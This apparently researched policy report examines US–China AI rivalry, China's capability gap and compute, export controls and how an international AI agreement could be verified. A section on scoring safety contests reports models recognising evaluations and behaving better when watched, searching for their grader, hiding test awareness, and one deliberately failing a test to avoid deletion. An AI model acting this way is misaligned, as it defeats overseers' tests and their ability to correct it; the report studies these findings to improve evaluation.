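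The safest defensive work tends to produce something everyone can use, such as a published fix or an early warning. A contest could reward this work by counting the flaws that each country reports and fixes in software both use, and give no credit for flaws that a government keeps secret.

### Research that rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop people from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. America gained too, because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

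Safety is often harder to separate from capability in AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both safer and more useful. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers in sharing safety research: it could make the most capable AI even more capable, help a rival catch up, reveal other secrets, or give someone a chance to plant hidden weaknesses. They examine four kinds of work for these dangers.

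| Kind of work | Example | Main danger | How suitable is it for sharing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to confirm how much compute a company used | Inspectors may learn about secret hardware, or a partner may build in a way to cheat | More suitable |
| Shared procedures | A common definition of an AI incident | A country may push for standards that favour its own companies | More suitable |
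| Infrastructure | Computers and software for safety experiments | People may use them to build more capable AI | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Tests of whether AI can help with cyberattacks | The tests may reveal secrets or ways to improve a model | Less suitable |

Evaluations can improve AI because testers try to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. Tests for weapons skills can also give a government a goal to work towards. Bucknall and colleagues consider tests for false or biased answers much easier to share than these.

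One proposal for reducing the danger of sabotage is to develop verification tools in public and pay people who find hidden weaknesses. Both governments would then have more reason to trust the results, and an agreement would be easier to check. Companies could also agree on how to protect their models' weights without revealing the details of their own security.

Scientists in the two countries already work together a great deal. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, though most of their papers have no foreign co-authors. Bucknall and colleagues looked mainly at the risks of cooperation, not at how much each kind of research would improve safety, and shared procedures may be easy to agree on partly because they change so little.

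### What would the score reward?

The obvious way to score a safety contest is to test how models behave, for example by giving each model thousands of tasks in which it could cheat or break a rule, and counting how often it does. These tests may become less reliable because models are getting better at noticing them. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one set of tests, a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases.

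A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it arises more often in tests than in ordinary work and changes how the model behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it. It also reports that some models searched for the program that would grade them.

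Suppose two models compete for a safety prize. Model A breaks the rules in 10% of tasks, whether or not it suspects a test. Model B never breaks them when it suspects a test, but otherwise breaks them 40% of the time. If model B suspects a test in 96% of the trials, it breaks the rules in only 1.6% of them and wins the prize. But if it suspects a test only 10% of the time in ordinary work, it breaks the rules in 36% of tasks there, which makes it more dangerous than model A.

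A developer could produce model B without meaning to. If its engineers keep changing a model until it passes the tests, they may teach it to recognise the tests rather than to behave well. Stronger competition for the prize would give them more reason to work this way.

Even experts with good access can find it hard to tell why a model behaves better. Anthropic and the UK institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested after the July incident. They disagreed over whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

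cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, examines the company's figures for a later model, Mythos 5.2. Using tools that read the model's internal activity, Anthropic found that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But it published little or nothing about how large the influence was, or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can correct the score.

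Testers can't rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the research institute IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised tests 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor recognised fewer tests but mentioned them more often. IAPS also describes a model that worked out the right answers, then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. A contest that penalised dangerous abilities could also reward this kind of deliberate failure.

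Resistance to misuse is easier to score. Testers can time how long skilled people take to get around a model's safeguards. The time British testers needed to find a general way around the safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. A model can't improve this score by behaving well only when it suspects a test, because the testers are trying to make it misbehave. To assess the risk of losing control of a model, testers could compare its behaviour in tests with a sample of its ordinary work, if customers' data stayed private.

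Governments could also count real accidents, but a company can lower its count by not looking for them. Anthropic, for example, first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. It found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, then widened the search to about 481 million and found nothing else as serious. A fairer score would reward a company for searching thoroughly and quickly telling the people affected, and deduct points when outsiders found something it had missed.

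## What China is aiming at, and how far behind it is

Whether America and China can replace a race to AGI with a safer contest depends partly on whether China is trying to build AGI and how far behind it is. Slowing down would be risky for America if China badly wanted AGI and was only weeks behind, but much less risky if China mostly wanted better factories and was a year behind.

Beijing's plans and spending, and the statements of officials and company leaders, give partly conflicting clues about its aims.

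### Plans

In 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". Its top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it. Their long-term goal is economic development. They want China to rely less on low-cost exports, and they hope spreading AI through the economy will help.

Beijing had a good opportunity to change course in 2024, when DeepSeek and its rival Zhipu (now Z.AI) released models that Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke rate as equal to the best Western ones. It responded by promoting adoption harder, through AI Plus. A reform resolution that Xi helped to draft the same year led to a law promising private companies stronger rights, which seems unlikely if Beijing were preparing a state crash programme.

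Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes three contests that matter more to Chinese developers than AGI does. The first is efficiency, or getting more out of each chip. Alibaba, for example, stores its models' numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory the models need. The second is worldwide adoption, which Chinese companies pursue by giving their models away and selling services around them. The third is putting AI into cars, phones and robots, and China's latest five-year plan makes this "embodied AI" a target industry.

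These plans are compatible with a race to AGI. A robot that could do any job in a factory would need something close to general intelligence. AI Plus also predates the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026. Any secret AGI programme would be left out of a published five-year plan.

### Money

American companies are spending far more on AI than China is. Brookings puts the announced spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Chinese industry ministry's target for national computing capacity comes with about $532 billion of planned investment over five years. That is about $106 billion a year, or a sixth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026. Much of the Chinese investment would probably pay for running existing models.

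Low spending is weak evidence of modest aims, though, when supply is short. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for customers at home.

Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is more revealing. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not Nvidia's best. The American terms capped Chinese sales at half the number sold to American customers and gave Washington 25% of the price, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). But Beijing added its own limits to protect Chinese chipmakers. In spring 2026, Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reported that Nvidia had apparently not sold China a single H200. In November, Bessent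 was still describing a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne.

A government that expected AGI within a year or two would want every chip it could get. Beijing seems to be preparing for a longer contest, in which it would be dangerous to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

### Statements

Some Chinese company leaders do talk about AGI. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions to a general lack of interest. They are important exceptions because their companies make some of China's best models. Wu told a company conference in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. But such talk also attracts investors and engineers, as it does in America.

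A Chinese company could try to build AGI even if Beijing had not decided to race. Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, says that DeepSeek's success surprised Beijing as well as Washington. He describes Chinese developers as fiercely competing with each other to survive. He also concedes that the state can direct them when it thinks vital interests are at stake. The state recently pushed some leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before releasing them. If Beijing did decide to race, it could use the expertise these companies already have.

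Most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted in 2025 that AGI was near, according to Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke. These advisers thought the methods of the time were promising but probably not enough to reach it. Triolo wrote in The Cairo Review that officials in Beijing knew the American argument about a decisive advantage but had probably not thought through its implications. The rapid progress of 2026 may have changed some of these views.

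Officials have said little in public to suggest such a change. In July, Chinese regulators defended distillation to their American counterparts as a normal technique. The ambassador has called for a race to the top on safety, and the commerce ministry has attacked Amodei's September essay. None of these statements declares AGI a national goal. They are weaker evidence than the unbought chips, because a government that had just started racing would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

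Most likely, Beijing wants a strong AI industry, including frontier models, but has not put AGI ahead of adoption and self-reliance. Those priorities could change within months, but China's chip supply would take years to catch up.

### How many months behind?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top model on the index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, runs its own tests on each important Chinese model and looks for the American model that did about as well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), for example, found that the model, which Z.ai released in June, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December.

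The sharpest disagreement is about Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and trailed only the two newest American models in a ranking by Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model did better on tests than it would in practice, partly because its developers had let it work at maximum effort. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, found it well below the best models at hacking.

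By November, commentators expected the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026) put it at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

| Source | What it covers | Estimated gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models from 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Graylin | Leading models in early 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | About 8 months |
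| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 months in hacking |
| Flanders-China | Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | A couple of weeks |
| thezvi | Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | At least 4 months, probably about 6 |
| Ahmed | Possible gap after the new American restrictions | Up to 9 months |

Other estimates give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3%.

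### Why the estimates disagree

When two models both score close to 100%, a small gap between their scores can hide a large difference. CAISI avoids this by measuring the odds that a model solves a task, with every 400 points on its scale multiplying those odds by ten. A model gains 400 points by going from 50% to 91%, and another 400 by going from 91% to 99%. The second gain is much smaller in percentage points, but it cuts failures by about nine-tenths.

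The choice of test matters even more. On a set of high-school competition problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview 95%. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview 80%. Easy tests can't separate the best models, and developers can prepare for public ones, but PortBench is hard and private. Z.AI had ranked GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own private test. CAISI is part of a government that wants to be ahead, so its results could be biased, but it first reproduced two of Z.AI's published results to check that it was running the model properly.

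The estimated gap also depends on how scores are converted into months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models in jumps, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 110 in April and 120 in July, and a Chinese model scores 114 in September. The Chinese model is five months behind if it is compared with the April model, which it beats, and two months behind if it is compared with the July model, which it doesn't beat. If American progress is drawn as a straight line between those two models, the gap is just under four months.

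Some widely quoted figures measure how far open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British estimate of four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI has found an average lag of four months since January 2026. These figures are a useful guide to China's lag because many of the best open models are Chinese, but they leave out any better models that Chinese companies keep closed.

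American companies also keep models to themselves. Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, during which comparing public models would have made China look closer than it was. As thezvi puts it, "the months are denser now": a six-month gap means more when AI is improving faster.

The best-supported estimate for mid-2026 is that China is about four to eight months behind the US. The claim that the gap is only a couple of weeks is hard to reconcile with Chinese models' weaker results on the hacking tests, which matter a great deal to both governments.

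### Compute

China has kept this close with much less compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's researchers estimate how much power a site can use from satellite photographs of its cooling equipment, then work out how many chips that power could run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

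The largest sites are a better guide to a country's capacity for training than to its total compute. A company that wants to train an enormous model benefits from having its chips close together, but it can serve customers from many smaller sites. Alexander's estimate that America has ten times as much compute in total could therefore be right even if the gap between individual data centres is larger. China's largest sites could grow quickly. Hart mentions that DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 newer Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia.

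The industry ministry's target for 2030 is 9,800 exaFLOPS, or 9,800 billion billion operations a second. An H100 can perform about a million billion, so the target equals roughly 10 million H100s, or eight or nine times the present capacity of Colossus 2. The equivalent would be fewer H100s if the ministry is counting less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster. Even the higher estimate describes a large national network that is not obviously meant to overtake America, which will have built much more by then.

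Huawei would struggle to supply it. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce only about 4% as much compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is slower. They don't expect it to catch up by 2030.

The scarcest part is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. In its full study of Huawei, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

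Poor software makes the shortage worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

Chinese developers have made up for this partly through better engineering and partly through American technology. According to *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), they relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and answers from American models.

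Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. Beijing encourages distillation because it produces small, cheap models for factories. A US official called it the main reason China had narrowed the gap, but two people who knew the Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with better algorithms, data and engineering.

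### How controls could slow China down

Around November 2026, Washington and the American laboratories restricted several of these sources of help. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November introduced licences to limit how much computing power Chinese companies could rent on advanced American chips in other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic had already made their models harder to distil.

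The first effects appeared quickly. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, partly because of the measures against distillation, and the rule could delay the model into 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to at least a year if it lost all its computing power abroad. Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba expected its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

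Slower releases could widen the gap. Suppose a Chinese company's new model is four months behind when it comes out. If the next one comes six months later, the company will be ten months behind by then and will have averaged seven. If the next one takes a year, the gap will reach 16 months and average ten. Other Chinese companies would release models in between, so the national gap would grow less.

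Some of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and companies that miss a deadline may want to blame Washington. The companies are also adapting by making their models more efficient, and controls on compute can't reverse those gains. In late November, Z.AI released a smaller model that it said could match others up to four times its size.

Chips that America hasn't sold could have the largest effect. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, estimates in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more compute than its own factories could provide before 2028 or 2029. Brookings argued in February that looser chip controls made sense if superintelligence was not close, and it thought AI progress had plateaued. After the advances of 2026, the same reasoning supports tighter controls.

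### How controls could convince China that it is in a race

Triolo argues that chip controls give Beijing a reason to take American talk of a decisive advantage seriously, and so help create the race America fears. He wrote that all the leading Chinese AI companies were civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces, and that the controls had punished them for military uses they weren't pursuing. In 2025, China retaliated against American controls by restricting exports of critical minerals. Triolo most fears that Beijing would act against Taiwan if it thought American companies were using Taiwanese chips to get close to AGI.

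Graylin, who has written with Triolo, compares the situation to a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or each can catch a hare alone, but someone who hunts the stag alone gets nothing. In his version, America is chasing superintelligence alone while China catches hares by putting AI to work. He wants both countries to concentrate on adoption now and pursue superintelligence together later, once they understand its risks. Advocates of winning would reject the comparison because they think America can reach superintelligence alone. The comparison describes the two countries' priorities well, but it doesn't settle what happens if one of them succeeds.

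Graylin's evidence about chips is stronger. He says the export controls have held back Chinese chipmakers in the short term but have clearly sped up work on domestic alternatives, and that America will have less to bargain with as China becomes more independent. Somala and Bye report that Huawei has since brought forward its plans for new chips. Hart adds that Chinese buyers avoid American chips even when they could get a licence.

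All this shows that export controls have pushed China into a race to make chips, but not that they have pushed it into a race to AGI. A country that only wanted AI in its factories would also want a chip supply that nobody could cut off. Still, if Beijing later decided to build AGI, being able to make more of its own chips would help.

Controls can therefore weaken China's ability to race while increasing its desire to do so. Which effect matters more depends on when AGI arrives. By Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei can't replace Nvidia before 2030, so controls would probably slow China if AGI came within the next few years. If AGI took another 15 years, China might have its own chips, have less to lose by ignoring Washington, and still resent American attempts to hold it back.

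### What an all-out effort would look like

China has too few chips to both spread AI through its economy and race to AGI at full speed, so it would have to choose. The clearest sign that it had chosen to race would be Beijing taking chips from competing companies and their customers and putting them into one or two giant training projects. At present the chips are divided among rivals such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which use many of them to serve customers.

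Outsiders might first notice a data centre growing much faster than expected. The Inner Mongolia site that Cottier and Bye studied is worth watching because it could expand to as many as 50 buildings, according to an unconfirmed report. But satellite images don't show whether a building's chips are training a new model or answering questions from millions of users. A slowdown in cloud services would be ambiguous too. Alibaba's seems to result from a chip shortage, but it might look much the same if the government had taken the chips.

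A change in Beijing's import policy would be easier to interpret. If Beijing dropped its limits and told companies to buy every H200 that Washington would license, it would be giving up some self-reliance for speed. It could also be revealing if Chinese laboratories stopped publishing their methods and model weights. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he guessed correctly that the Americans were working on a bomb. But a company might close its models simply to earn more from them, as Alibaba has considered doing. It would be much harder to find an innocent explanation if several companies stopped publishing just as their chips moved to a single project.

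## Whether an agreement could be checked, and how long it would hold

Outsiders can see a data centre growing but not what its chips are doing, so an agreement would have to let inspectors in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks: confirming that companies trained and ran their models as they said, that the models met the agreed rules, that known data centres had no computing time left over for secret work, and that nobody had a hidden data centre.

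Inspectors would also have to work quickly. Finding a secret project a week before it produced superintelligence would hardly help. The response window, the time a country has to act after its rival starts cheating, therefore matters as much as the chance of catching the rival.

### Following the chips

Inspectors would start with chips, which are much harder to hide than algorithms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend following the chips rather than searching for secret buildings. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which hold AI chips, while fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Inspectors would work forward from the factory:

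1. At the factory, they record the identity of every AI chip and watch what leaves.
2. Each buyer registers its chips and their location, and updates the register after selling or moving them.
3. Inspectors visit the registered sites and look for a random sample of the chips.
4. Both countries watch the gates, and cameras watch the chips between visits.

None of this needs new technology. Scher and Thiergart think a register and physical counts could be ready in less than a year, and jointly monitored gates in less than two. Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. If a company had secretly moved 5% of the chips out of a large site, inspectors who picked 60 chips at random from the register and looked for them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. It would be harder to get permission to enter, and to start a register when millions of chips are already in use.

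A server could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within two thousandths must be within about 200 kilometres of the server. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret digital key, and a government that extracted the key could make another chip answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of tracking to take two to four years. A tamper-proof processor attached to existing chips might take one or two years to develop and another year to install.

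Countries can look for undeclared sites without anyone's permission, for example by using satellites to detect cooling equipment and heat. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that construction visible from space did not always match what companies had announced. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests also checking electricity use, customs records and large payments, but describes ways to evade each method. A country could build underground, pump the heat into a lake, put the data centre inside a power plant or buy chips through shell companies. Scher and Thiergart think such searches might find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but would not rely on them.

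### The missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, mainly because modern data centres are so large that they are hard to hide. According to *Introducing Plan A*, inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising their podcast's interview with Kokotajlo, write that about 99% of compute is in large sites that countries could declare.

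The 98.5% is a forecast of how well a deal would work. The team assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that America carries out its side competently. It thinks China could then keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without America getting clear proof of it. If China has a tenth as much compute as America, 1.4% of the world's total is about a seventh of China's own.

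Smuggling figures provide a rough check on Plan A's estimate of lost compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's compute, twice Plan A's figure. But Chinese officials may know about chips that American officials have lost track of, and could declare them. The smuggled chips' share of compute would also shrink as new chips were added. If the world's compute doubled every year, the chips smuggled by 2025 would make up about 0.2% of it by the end of 2029.

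How much harm the missing chips could do depends on the agreement. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's AI compute was equal to about 330,000 H100s, or four of the Horinger data centres in Inner Mongolia. Running together at full speed, that many chips could pass the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty, 10²⁴ FLOP, in about an hour. To enforce a halt with such a low limit, governments would have to find almost every chip or stop people from learning how to use the hidden ones, which is one purpose of the draft's ban on research. Plan A can tolerate more hidden chips, because it estimates that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

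That estimate depends on controlling methods as well as chips. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by about two-thirds a year, in less than four years the missing 1.5% could do what all the world's chips could do when the deal began. Plan A would therefore have to restrict new training methods much more tightly than new data centres.

### What are the chips computing?

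Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips are doing. One method is to repeat some of a company's work. Suppose a company says it spent March answering customers' questions and training a small medical model. Inspectors could check this in five steps:

1. During March, the company's computers produce a short code for each piece of data and software they use. The code works like a fingerprint: it reveals nothing about the contents, but any later change to them would produce a different code.
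2. Inspectors choose some of the recorded work at random.
3. The company sends the data and software for that work to a neutral data centre, which both countries have built and guard together and where neither can read them.
4. Computers there check the fingerprints, repeat the work and compare the results. The inspecting country can add secret tests of its own, for example to look for a forbidden training method.
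5. Only the verdict leaves the building.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) bases its main proposals on a neutral data centre of this kind. The hard part is building one that neither country's spies can get into, since it would handle some of both countries' most valuable secrets.

Inspectors then add up the chip-hours they have confirmed. The unconfirmed chip-hours must be too few for a forbidden training run, which is a demanding standard. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Even if inspectors confirmed 95% of them, the remaining 5% would be enough to exceed MIRI's limit. If a cheater could spread the training over a year, inspectors would have to confirm about 99.7% of that year's chip-hours.

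Limiting the connections between chips would expose fewer secrets. Chips that train a large model together exchange enormous amounts of data, while a chatbot's written answers take up very little. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not easily train a large model together. Inspectors could check this with visits and cameras, without seeing any code, and existing equipment would need only minor changes. But the limits could rule out uses such as making videos, and researchers may find better ways to train over slow connections.

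Inspectors could also attach devices to the network cables and compare the traffic with the company's records. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that devices between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Traffic between the chips inside is far heavier, so devices there would probably have to be introduced gradually. Power monitoring would be easier to evade, because a government could slow training slightly so that its power use looked like that of running models for customers.

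Some AI chips already have security features that can help prove which software they ran. It is unclear whether these features would withstand tampering by a government that has the chip and billions to spend. No one can fully check a finished advanced chip for hidden weaknesses without destroying it. Harack and colleagues see more promise in simpler devices outside the chip, which the two countries could make together, perhaps after only several months of focused work. Installing and testing them across whole data centres would take much longer.

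Harack and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but that countries could after five years of serious effort. They base this on pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies can train large models across many small sites and that the rules cover secret military work. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI inside weapons. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, but warn that a determined government could probably get round the hardware checks until researchers make substantial progress.

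Alexander is more optimistic and writes in *Introducing Plan A* that the necessary monitoring technology is one to two years away. The estimates are easier to reconcile if he means a first version, since equipment that catches crude cheating should arrive well before equipment that withstands a government's best hackers. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might then add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

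### People who might talk

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose a violation without the others. Three use hardware: security features in the chips, devices on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and could start soonest. They are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work.

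Whistleblowers have exposed large frauds. American securities regulators pay them 10–30% of the resulting penalties, and Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for revealing that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. An engineer who reported on a secret military project would take a much bigger risk, and the government might stop staff from contacting inspectors. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. If inspectors spoke to everyone, a meeting would not mark anyone as an informer.

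The more people work on a secret project, the more likely it is that someone will reveal it. If each of 500 people independently had a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 92%. With 50 people, it would be 22%. AI could make such projects easier to hide, because a project that used AI agents in place of engineers would need fewer people.

| Check | What exists today | What is still missing | Estimated time |
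|---|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Chip identifiers, cameras and trained inspectors | Access to sites, and a record of existing chips | Less than 1 year (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Watching data centre gates | Fences and cameras | Joint monitoring | Less than 2 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Tracking chips remotely | Ways to time a chip's reply | Keys that a government cannot extract | 2 to 4 years (Scher and Thiergart) |
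| Confirming what chips compute | Some security features, and methods for repeating work | A neutral data centre, and devices that withstand attack | About 5 years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) |
| Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence | All three, in other fields | Access to staff, and protection for informers | Little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |

### When openness is dangerous

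A government may refuse inspections even if it has no plans to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises a 2020 argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Inspectors who see enough to rule out forbidden weapons may also learn where the permitted weapons are and how to destroy them. If they see less, they may miss a violation, so sometimes no amount of access is both enough for one country and safe for the other.

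In the 1990s, American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces, which gave Iraq a reason to obstruct inspectors whether or not it was hiding anything. AI inspections could create similar fears. Knowing how a data centre gets its power and cooling could help someone disable it, and a spy could copy a model's weights, the main thing the inspectors were there to protect.

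The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 solved this problem for one class of weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, 2,692 in all. A Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the banned SS-20 and went on making a permitted long-range missile that looked similar in its container. American inspectors lived near the factory for years and used X-rays to tell the two apart. Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah. Harack and colleagues note that new ways of checking missiles helped make the treaty possible. The inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it.

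An AI agreement would be harder to check than the treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile. That treaty banned the missile however it was used, but the same AI chip could serve a hospital or train a forbidden model. An inspector at the gate would also miss a finished model sent out over the internet. A single hidden AI project might be decisive, whereas a few hidden missiles could not have won a nuclear war for the United States or the Soviet Union, because both had thousands of other warheads.

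An agreement on AI would also be easier in some ways than one on nuclear weapons. The two countries could use a neutral data centre to answer questions about a model without showing it to anyone, whereas a human inspector would remember what he saw. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI chips away from military bases and other secret equipment, so that inspectors could visit without learning much else. Kokotajlo says governments have more reason to restrain their own AI than their own nuclear weapons, because AI is much more likely than a missile to turn on its owner or help a president become a dictator at home.

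### How long would there be to respond?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, uses a mathematical model to estimate how long an AI agreement could last. In the model, a leader and a follower that is six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. If the follower secretly resumes development, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

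At the beginning, this response window lasts 12 months, twice the lead. The follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader's ideas (knowledge spillover), so it slows down as it gets closer and has less to learn. Suppose it starts 100 points behind, gains 3.4 points a month through its own research, and picks up 13.3% of the remaining gap each month from the leader. At first it gains 16.7 points a month, which would close the gap in six months if it continued. But once it is 20 points behind, it gains only about six a month, so catching up takes 12 months.

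The window then shrinks, even though neither country's AI has improved. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months as companies keep installing chips, and that research goes twice as fast when compute quadruples. After 24 months the follower has 16 times as much compute and its own research can go four times as fast, so it needs only 5.74 months to catch up.

Whether the follower is tempted depends on what each outcome is worth. Gan gives both countries the same illustrative values:

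- 2.5 if both keep the agreement
- 3.2 for a country that cheats and gets away with it
- 1.0 if both race
- 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival gets away with cheating

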